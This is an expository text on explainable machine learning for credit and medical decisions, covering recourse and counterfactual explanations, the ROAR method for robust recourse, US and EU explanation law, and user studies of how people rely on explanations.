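Developers have been the main users of model explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not use explanations, and around thirty came from organisations that used explanations or advised others on them. In the second group, the most common audience was machine-learning engineers, who used explanations to check what a model had learned. Experts such as loan officers and content moderators came next, and few explanations reached the people affected by the decisions.

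One organisation wanted to use influence functions to show drivers which past drivers had most influenced their insurance premiums. The functions took too long to compute, and they mostly picked out unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium, so customers would have learned little about their own. Another organisation calculated Shapley values for lenders, which produced statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". This could show a risk analyst that the model depends heavily on age, but an applicant cannot change her age, and the percentage does not show whether a different age would have changed the decision.

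Explanations also often reflected spurious correlations, which made them useful to engineers but awkward to give customers as reasons. The interviews are from 2020 or earlier, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the same non-profit association, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common this pattern is now.

### One refusal, two readers

Consider an invented credit model with three features:

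score = 0.05 × income − 0.04 × utilisation − 0.5 × recent move − 0.5

Income is in thousands of pounds. Utilisation is the percentage of the applicant's credit-card limit that she is using. Recent move is 1 if she has changed address in the past year and 0 if not. The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of £40,000, utilisation of 60% and a recent move scores 2 − 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.4, so the lender refuses her.

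The average applicant earns £50,000 and uses 30% of their credit limit, and one in five applicants has recently moved. This gives an average score of 0.7. Compared with that average, the refused applicant's attributions are −0.5 for income, −1.2 for utilisation and −0.4 for the move. They add up to −2.1, the difference between the two scores.

The lender's engineer would probably worry most about the move, although it has the smallest attribution. Low income and heavy card use are obviously connected to trouble repaying a loan. Moving might have predicted default only in the training data, for example because a large employer had closed and many people had left town. To find out, she needs to look at thousands of applications and test the model on data from elsewhere.

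The applicant can tell from the attributions that her card use counted against her, but not how much she would have to reduce it. If she brought it down to the average of 30%, she would score −0.2 and the lender would refuse her again. She needs to know that 25% would have been enough. The table gives this and three other changes, assuming her card has a limit of £10,000.

| Change | New score | What she would have to do |
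|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 25% | 0 | Repay £3,500 |
| Income of £68,000 | 0 | Earn £28,000 more |
| No recent move | −0.9 | Wait, but the lender would still refuse her |
| No recent move and utilisation of 37.5% | 0 | Wait and repay £2,250 |

The suspect feature, a recent move, did not decide this applicant's case, but it would decide others. Someone with the same income and a recent move, but utilisation of 35%, scores −0.4 and would have scored 0.1 without the move. The attribution for the move is −0.4 for both people, so neither can learn from it whether they would have got the loan without the move.

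The engineer and the applicant therefore need different things from an explanation:

| | Engineer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Patterns across many applications | Her own application |
| What she hopes to change | The model | Her circumstances, or the decision itself |
| What she knows | How models work | Her own life and finances |
| Main question | What did the model use? | Was that a good reason to refuse me, and what can I do? |
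| Interests | Shares the lender's interest in finding faults | May want information that the lender would rather keep private |

### Whether the decision was justified

If the lender published its formula, any applicant could calculate her own score and see that a recent move lowers it as much as a £10,000 drop in income, but she still would not know why the move counts that much. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that describing a model's rules does not justify them, and that people also need to know "Why are these the rules?"

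Once people can see a rule, they usually judge it by intuition, looking for a sensible story behind it. This worked for the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, because doctors knew enough about asthma to see the mistake. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on a history of skin cancer instead. Doctors would have had no obvious reason to accept or reject the pattern, which might have been real. In a real example from employment, one analysis found that workers who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs.

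Intuition can also make a bad rule look reasonable. The story that people who move house are unsettled and so miss payments sounds equally plausible whether or not the pattern holds outside the training data. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people would not have guessed, so requiring every rule to be intuitive would exclude some good ones.

Selbst and Barocas recommend asking how the developers built the model and having them document their choices. In the loan example, the lender could record where its data came from, why it included changes of address, and whether it tried a model without them. If the engineer's tests showed that leaving them out made no difference to accuracy in other towns, the lender would have little reason to keep them. But accuracy alone cannot justify a rule, because a feature such as race might predict default and still be an unacceptable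 reason to refuse a loan.

Most applicants could not assess this evidence themselves. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, suggest that experts test and document the model as a whole, and that the public receive assurance that they have done so to a proper standard. This seems sensible, but it leaves a gap for individuals, because a model can be reliable in general and still be wrong about one person.

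### Grounds for contesting a decision

To contest a decision, a person needs some evidence that it was wrong. For Huang and Grote, this means information that shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. They contrast this with recourse, where the person accepts the decision and asks how to get a better one next time. Recourse assumes that a loan applicant and the lender are cooperating, but an applicant who contests a decision is the lender's opponent, and the lender may prefer that she not find the error.

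The two aims also call for different counterfactuals. Recourse requires changes that the person can make, while the most useful counterfactual for contesting a decision often changes something she cannot, such as her race. Wachter and colleagues used a data set known to produce models biased against black students. Their small network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. In the counterfactual for one black student, the predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. A student cannot follow that as advice, but it is good evidence that the network used race.

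A lender that always reports the easiest change would hide this kind of evidence. The applicant with 35% utilisation would learn that 25% would have been enough, but not that her move had made the difference. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations can make people think a decision depended on things they control when it largely depended on a fixed characteristic. A list of the factors that counted most against the applicant is less likely to hide this, though it may not tell her how to get the loan.

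Huang and Grote therefore argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an unacceptable feature, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. Such counterfactuals can be hard to find. An employer's model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone who tested race and sex separately would miss this. With two suspect features there are three combinations to test, with five there are 31, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to report can leave out the damaging ones.

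Mistakes in the data are easier to deal with. Suppose the applicant uses 20% of her card limit, but the lender has recorded 60%. She will notice the mistake immediately if the lender tells her that 25% would have been enough, but not if it tells her that an income of £68,000 would have been enough. Huang and Grote point out that the lender could show her the record and ask whether it is correct. That would work well for three features, and the lender could still give her a counterfactual too. Wachter and colleagues were concerned about cases where an organisation holds tens of thousands of items about a person. In such cases, a counterfactual could help by narrowing down what to check.

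Patients may know relevant facts that the model lacks. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a patient because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would be lower" shows him which assumption to challenge. If he treated it as advice and changed his diet, he might harm himself.

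He can use the counterfactual this way only if he knows something about iron, fatigue and his own condition. Huang and Grote suggest that people should be able to put a limited number of their own questions to a model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. This would make it harder for an organisation to choose only convenient explanations. It would also cost money and could expose the model. If the lender answered with exact scores, four well-chosen questions would reveal every number in the loan formula. Huang and Grote present their idea as a practical proposal and have not tested it.

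### From a counterfactual to something a person can do

Most methods for finding recourse look for the easiest change that would reverse the decision. If x is the person's current record and M is the model, the method chooses a new record x′ that minimises c(x, x′), a measure of how difficult the change is, subject to M(x′) = approved. The developer can also rule out changes to features such as age. This formulation does not specify how to compare the difficulty of changing different features.

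Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much the feature typically varies among the people in the data, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and 20 percentage points for utilisation. For the refused applicant, earning £28,000 more counts as a change of 2.8 and reducing utilisation by 35 points counts as a change of 1.75, so the method recommends reducing utilisation. If incomes in the data varied twice as much, earning more would count as a change of only 1.4, and the method would recommend that instead, even though the applicant and the model were the same.

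The choice of distance can matter a lot. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared differences on the law-school data, some counterfactuals included impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing each feature's difference by its typical variation fixed this, but the resulting distance still does not measure how hard a change is for a particular person. Barocas and colleagues point out that, with this scaling, two lenders could give the same person different advice just because their customers differ.

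They also question the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. The applicant can reduce her utilisation to 25% by repaying £3,500 or by getting the card company to raise her limit to £24,000. The model would approve her either way, although in the second case she would still owe £6,000.

An action can also change several features at once. Another applicant earns £40,000, uses 40% of her card limit and has not moved recently. She scores −0.1, so an extra £2,000 of income would get her the loan. If she earns it by taking a job in another city, the recent move will lower her score to −0.5, even though the advice was correct about the model. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example in which a new job raises a person's income but resets her length of employment. If a lender mentions only the features to change, applicants may not know which others they need to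 keep the same.

Other problems depend on the model and the loan:

- **Overshooting:** A model might favour people who have been in their jobs for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. Someone who follows advice to stay longer could then stay too long.
- **Interest rates:** An applicant might learn how to qualify for an expensive loan when a different change would have got her a cheap one. The lender chooses which outcome to explain, and it may choose the more profitable one.
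- **Other parts of life:** Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should probably not stay in her old one to improve a credit score.

Causal recourse is meant to solve part of this problem. As Huang and Grote explain, Karimi and colleagues argued in 2021 that a method should recommend actions and work out their effects, instead of treating each feature as if it could change alone. This requires a causal model, which describes how a change in one feature affects the others. Suppose that each extra £1,000 of income lets the refused applicant reduce her utilisation by one percentage point. Each extra £1,000 would then raise her score by 0.05 directly and by 0.04 through lower utilisation, or 0.09 in total. She would need about £15,600 more income instead of £28,000.

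This advice is reliable only if the causal model is accurate. If the applicant spent the extra money on rent, she would still need the full £28,000. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out of their method because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They argued that counterfactuals can still show which facts mattered in a past decision. Leaving out the causal model is reasonable for someone checking her record for mistakes, but much less so for someone about to change jobs.

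Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes. In one of its counterfactuals, a patient would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. A borrower who changes the lender's decision has what she wanted, but a patient wants to avoid diabetes, and changing a number that the network uses may do nothing about the disease. She needs medical evidence about which treatments work, and an explanation of the network cannot provide it.

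### When a repair breaks the advice

Suppose the first applicant repays £3,500 and brings her utilisation down to 25%. Meanwhile, the engineer has confirmed that the recent move is a spurious feature, removed it and retrained the model, which changed the weight on utilisation from 0.04 to 0.07. With the other numbers unchanged, the applicant now scores 2 − 1.75 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed to cut her utilisation to about 21% for approval.

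Both explanations were correct when the lender's staff produced them. The applicant's was useful only if the model stayed the same, but the engineer used hers to change it. The repair removed a feature that had counted against the applicant, yet she still lost the loan. A different repair could just as easily have helped her, since retraining can raise or lower any of the weights.

Credit models often change for more routine reasons too, such as a recession. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, found that retraining on new or corrected data could invalidate recourse from the leading methods, including causal ones. They also proved a trade-off between how much a person must change to follow the recourse and the risk that a later model will reject her anyway. The smallest sufficient change leaves a person just inside the approval boundary, as the applicant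 was at 25%, so a small shift in the boundary can put her outside it.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR that prepares for such shifts. It chooses the new record x″ that solves:

min over x″ of max over δ of [ℓ(M_δ(x″), approved) + λc(x, x″)]

M_δ is the model after its weights change by δ. The loss ℓ is large when that model would refuse the person, and λ sets how much it matters how hard the advice is to follow. The method repeatedly finds the weight change that would make the current advice least effective, then adjusts the advice so that it still works after that change.

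In the loan example, suppose the weight on utilisation could end up anywhere from 0.04 to 0.07, and the penalty for a recent move anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, both are at their maximum, and the applicant would have to repay about £4,600 instead of £3,500 to bring her utilisation down to about 14%. Repaying that much would protect her against every model in those ranges, including the one the engineer produced.

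Upadhyay and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. One had records of about 1,000 German loan applicants, before and after corrections to coding errors. Another covered 2,102 small-business loans in California from different periods, and the third covered 649 students at two Portuguese schools. The researchers generated advice for one model, trained a second model on the changed data, and checked how much of the advice still worked. The table gives the results for logistic regression, with the average size of the advised changes in brackets. This size is the sum of the changes to all the features, measured on a common scale.

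| Type of recourse | Corrected data | Different period | Different school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 54% (1.02) | 31% (3.57) | 29% (8.37) |
| Cheapest actionable change | 53% (0.85) | 16% (1.50) | 43% (5.29) |
| ROAR | 94% (3.13) | 98% (3.14) | 67% (10.88) |
| Causal recourse | 93% (4.73) | Not tested | Not tested |
| ROAR with causal recourse | 100% (6.77) | Not tested | Not tested |

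Nearly all of the ordinary methods' advice worked on the original models, as intended. On the corrected data, which most closely match an engineer's repair, almost half of it stopped working. The results varied considerably between splits of the data. ROAR's advice was much more reliable but required about three times as much change from the person following it. On the business loans, it was more reliable and required slightly less change than the nearest counterfactual.

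Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that causal recourse held up well because it accounts for how features affect one another. But it also recommended much larger changes, which alone might explain the result. The researchers could test it only on the German data because they had no causal model for the other datasets.

For neural networks, ROAR used simple local approximations from LIME. After the change in data, 97% of its advice still worked for both the business loans and the students. On the German data, only 78% of its advice worked on the original network, and 72% worked after the correction. The nearest counterfactual always worked on the original network and worked 47% of the time after the correction. A lender using ROAR should therefore check each recommendation on the current model before giving it to anyone.

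These experiments did not include a repair that deliberately removed a spurious feature. ROAR is meant for fairly small changes in a model, and a repair may be large because it stops the model using something it relied on. But the lender's engineer may know what change is coming. If she had already trained the repaired loan model, the lender could have told the applicant to aim for 21% instead of preparing for every possible model.

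*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) lists two other kinds of reliability that people need: similar people should get similar advice, and the advice should still work if someone follows it slightly imperfectly. The original loan advice fails the second test, because an applicant who reached 26% instead of 25% would score −0.04. Researchers were still working on longer-lasting advice in 2025 (*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*).

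The lender could also honour its earlier advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could use the old model for people who had received advice from it, or promise them a particular outcome if they met the stated conditions within a fixed time. The applicant would then get her loan at 25%, and the lender would accept the extra risk. This seems fair when she has spent money because of the lender's advice. Keeping the old model would be a bad idea for a diagnosis, because a hospital should not keep using a network once it knows that the network's output depends on a tag instead of the knee.

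Before releasing a repaired model, the engineer could test it on everyone who recently received advice from the lender, assuming each person had followed that advice exactly. This would show how many of them the model would still refuse. The lender could then decide whether to honour the old advice or send these applicants new targets before they spent any more money.

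## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

A lender can choose whether to honour its old advice, but the law requires it to give refused applicants at least some explanation. Its developers can most easily produce a ranked list of attributions, which shows the features that counted most against the applicant. How far this list satisfies the law depends on where the applicant lives and who made the decision.

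### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a written refusal must contain either the specific reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones, and a lender cannot simply tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

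The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, requires lenders in its official *Comment for 1002.9* to describe accurately the factors they scored. They must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. Regulation B therefore requires reasons to be faithful, whether or not they are plausible. For example, a lender must disclose a recent move if it was a principal reason for refusing a loan.

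Under the commentary, however, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". There is no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If she passes the automated scoring but a loan officer then refuses her, the lender must give the officer's reasons, and attributions for the model would explain the wrong decision. The lender also cannot just pass on the key factors behind a credit score it obtained from another company. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose those factors, but the CFPB states that they do not replace the lender's own reasons.

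### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders usually express their reasons in short standard phrases, often called reason codes. The commentary accepts two ways of choosing them when a lender uses a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who only just passed.

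The table shows the results of both methods for the invented loan model, in which the refused applicant scored −1.4 and needed 0 to pass. In this example, applicants who just passed earn £40,000 on average and use 35% of their credit limit, and one in five has recently moved.

| Factor | Her points | Average for all applicants | Shortfall | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
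| Income | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Card use | −2.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| Recent move | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "card use" and "income", and the second produces "card use" and "length of residence". The commentary allows either list. The second seems more useful to her because its shortfalls add up to the 1.4 points she needed. The first could lead her to look for a better-paid job, even though she already earns as much as the people who narrowly passed.

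For a simple model like this one, the shortfalls against all applicants equal Shapley values measured from the average applicant, with the sign reversed. A ranked list of attributions is therefore very close to what the CFPB describes. But in a neural network, the effect of income may depend on everything else in the application, so income has no points of its own and the lender has to use an attribution method to divide up the score.

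A lender with such a model can calculate an attribution for every feature, discard the features that helped the applicant, group related features under one phrase and print the phrases with the largest totals. Accuracy can suffer in several ways:

- **Grouping:** Suppose missed payments lowered a score by 0.5 and four measures of card use lowered it by 0.2 each. Missed payments come first if the lender ranks features separately, but card use comes first, at 0.8, if it adds the four together. Adding can also hide a factor, when one measure of card use lowers the score by 0.6 and another raises it by 0.5.
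- **Combinations:** In the earlier example of Shapley values, low income and missed payments raised the predicted risk of default from 10% to 34%. Of those 24 points, 8 arose only because the applicant had both. Two separate reason codes cannot show this.
- **Size:** The applicant sees "card use" and "income" but not that one counted more than twice as much as the other.
- **The choice of method:** Different attribution methods can rank the same features differently, which may change the reasons in the letter.

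The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. This test is hard to apply to a model that doesn't assign separate points to each factor, because there may be no standard result to compare with. The commentary requires accurate reasons but does not name an attribution method or set a test of faithfulness, so a lender could follow a sensible procedure and still report a reason that had little to do with its model's decision.

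### The withdrawn circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even when their complex algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the sample forms that accompany Regulation B if that reason does not accurately describe their own.

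The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) quotes the official notice as calling the withdrawals "not necessarily final". The notice also stated that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both circulars in June 2026.

The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary. A lender must still describe the factors it actually scored, and neither the regulation nor the commentary makes an exception for complicated models. It is reasonable to infer that a lender that cannot identify its reasons still breaks the rule, but lenders and applicants can no longer cite current CFPB guidance for this.

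### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many kinds of decision, including credit. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

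The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, an earlier ruling had established that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, a scoring company could argue that its customer had made the decision.

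Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how her score was produced. The score the company sent her indicated that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had classed her as not creditworthy.

A court in Vienna later appointed an expert, who recommended that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the woman's value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

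The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must give one even if its calculations are complicated. It would also have to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.

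The judgment does not create a general duty to disclose formulas. The CJEU rejected a formula alone as an explanation and cited official guidelines under which organisations need not disclose their full algorithm. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) therefore goes further than the judgment when it summarises it as requiring detailed information on "the data and formulas". An organisation may still include its formula, and a short one like the invented lender's might help.

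A ranked list of attributions would probably not be enough by itself either, though the judgment did not consider one. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand both which data the organisation used and how it used them. A list such as "card use, income, length of residence" shows which data counted most but little about how the lender used them. The statement about equal weighting had a similar weakness, because it described the weights but did not make the score understandable.

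The court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the loan applicant that card use of 25% would have been enough. The court's suggestion is only an example, and the judgment does not specify which changes an organisation should report.

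The CJEU reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their right to contest an automated decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to their own data, so they can check it for mistakes. The loan applicant could therefore ask for the recorded figure for her card use as well as an explanation of the decision.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. Austrian law partly supported this, because it generally denied access where disclosure would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

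The applicant may not see the secret material under this procedure, but an independent body can examine it. A lender that only sends out reason codes, by contrast, keeps control of the evidence that would show whether those codes are accurate. The procedure could also help when an organisation reports only convenient counterfactuals, because a regulator with access to the model could test others.

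### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers fully automated decisions, so it may not apply when a loan officer genuinely considers a model's score along with other evidence before deciding. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this large gap. It applies to decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if those decisions are not fully automated.

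A person may ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be of a type listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure, which Article 86 excludes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or set prices for life and health insurance.

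The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the Act's name for the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys a credit model from another company therefore has to explain its own decisions, and will need enough information from the developer to do so.

Article 86 requires the deployer to give the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It does not specify a format or define "main elements". A ranked list might cover some of the main elements, but it would not show what role the model played. To understand that role, the applicant would need to know, for instance, whether the loan officer could overrule the score and whether he looked at anything else.

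Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, infers that the article matters only when a person has no such right under the GDPR. That is a natural reading, although Article 86 does not name the GDPR.

The patient with the knee diagnosis might have no right to an explanation under either law. Annex III covers emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but it does not list diagnosis in general. Diagnostic software can be high-risk under the Act's rules for medical devices, but Article 86 does not cover systems classified that way. If a doctor makes the diagnosis with the network's help, the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions probably do not apply either. She would have to rely on whatever medical law requires her doctor to tell her.

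### When Article 86 takes effect

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A few days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

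People probably cannot use Article 86 in practice yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission told member states that Article 86 would have no practical effect until the classification rules applied. The presentation is not binding law and concerned an earlier proposal, but the final amendment postponed the same rules. People will therefore probably be able to use Article 86 for credit decisions from 2 December 2027.

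Even then, the Act will apply to systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private lender could therefore keep using an older credit model without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one.

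If the engineer repairs an older credit model by removing the recent move and retraining it in 2028, the change might be significant enough to bring the model under the Act. The amendment does not specify whether such a repair would count. A small change to one weight seems less likely to count than a new set of features, but that is an inference from the word "significant".

### One refusal, three possible letters

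Different explanations suit Regulation B and the GDPR. The table shows how three letters to the refused loan applicant might fare under each law if each letter contained only the explanation shown. Apart from the rejection of complex formulas under the GDPR, these outcomes are inferences from the legal texts, not rulings.

| The letter contains | Regulation B | GDPR, after the 2025 judgment |
|---|---|---|
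| "Card use, income, length of residence" | Probably enough, if these were the main factors scored | Probably not enough, because it does not explain how the lender used the data |
| The full scoring formula | Probably not enough, because she must work out the principal reasons herself | Not enough if the formula is complex |
| "We would have approved you with card use of 25%" | Probably not enough, because it leaves out other principal reasons | A court might accept it, but it does not show which other data the lender used |

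A lender that wanted to meet both standards could combine the first and third letters. It could list the data it used, state which factors counted most against the applicant and by roughly how much, and give several changes that would have led to approval. For Article 86, it would also say whether a person reviewed the score and what else that person considered. This requires no new kinds of explanation, but the lender's developers would have to check the reasons against the model, and someone would have to write them in plain language.

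The combined letter would still not tell her why a recent move should count against a borrower. Regulation B expressly does not require the lender to explain that. She could raise the question herself, because the GDPR lets her contest a fully automated decision, but the 2025 judgment requires the lender to explain how it reached the decision, not to prove that each factor predicts default outside its training data.

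## What happens when people are shown debugging explanations

A lender can send a refused applicant a lawful and accurate letter that she cannot use, so only experiments can show whether an explanation helps someone who did not build the model. Many experiments put people in the role of an operator, who sees a model's advice and then makes the decision. The main danger for operators is overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice. They can also reject correct advice, which is called underreliance.

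A good explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a model's advice on yes-or-no questions, whether it is right or wrong. If the advice is right 80% of the time, people gain 8 points of accuracy from the cases where it is right and lose 2 from the rest, so their accuracy rises by 6 points even though they are no better at judging the advice. In a group of cases where the model is wrong 80% of the time, such as arthritic knees without a tag, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 6 points.

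A useful experiment therefore has to include some wrong advice, and not all experiments do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but its participants saw only correct advice.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased advice and heat maps that exposed the bias. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. Half also saw heat maps whenever a model gave advice.

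One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as at high risk of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73%. The table shows the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Advice only | Advice and heat maps |
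|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians had lost because of the biased advice. That difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

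Jabbour explains the failure by saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone must work out that the model is estimating age, and that its prediction of pneumonia is therefore unreliable. Spotting the bias still does not settle the diagnosis, because an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia. The clinician has to ignore the model's advice and start again from the symptoms and the X-ray. A developer who saw the same heat map could look for the pattern in hundreds of other patients without having to diagnose any of them.

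Heat maps may add little even when a model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

### When people can see the whole model

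Heat maps can be unfaithful or hard to read, so a better explanation might have helped the clinicians. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested an explanation that was perfectly faithful because it was the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose the apartments so that both versions made the same prediction for nearly all of them.

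The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who were shown the weights could see the cause of the error, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

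A short warning about the case was therefore more helpful than a full description of the model. Similarly, a doctor using the knee network might find the warning "this image contains a hospital tag, which can mislead the network" more useful than a heat map. But the hospital can write that warning only after a developer has found the fault, and by then repairing the network would usually be better.

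### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations used models that were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people with the model's help 75%, and the model alone 87%. Anything that made people defer to the model would have looked useful, even though using the model alone would have been more accurate.

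Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or, for the LSAT, a short argument written by a person.

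On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model 84%. With the model's help, people scored 89% when they saw only its confidence and 88% when they also saw the words that most influenced its answer. The explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average.

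Book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% on the reviews the model got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that noticing them taught people to rely on the model less.

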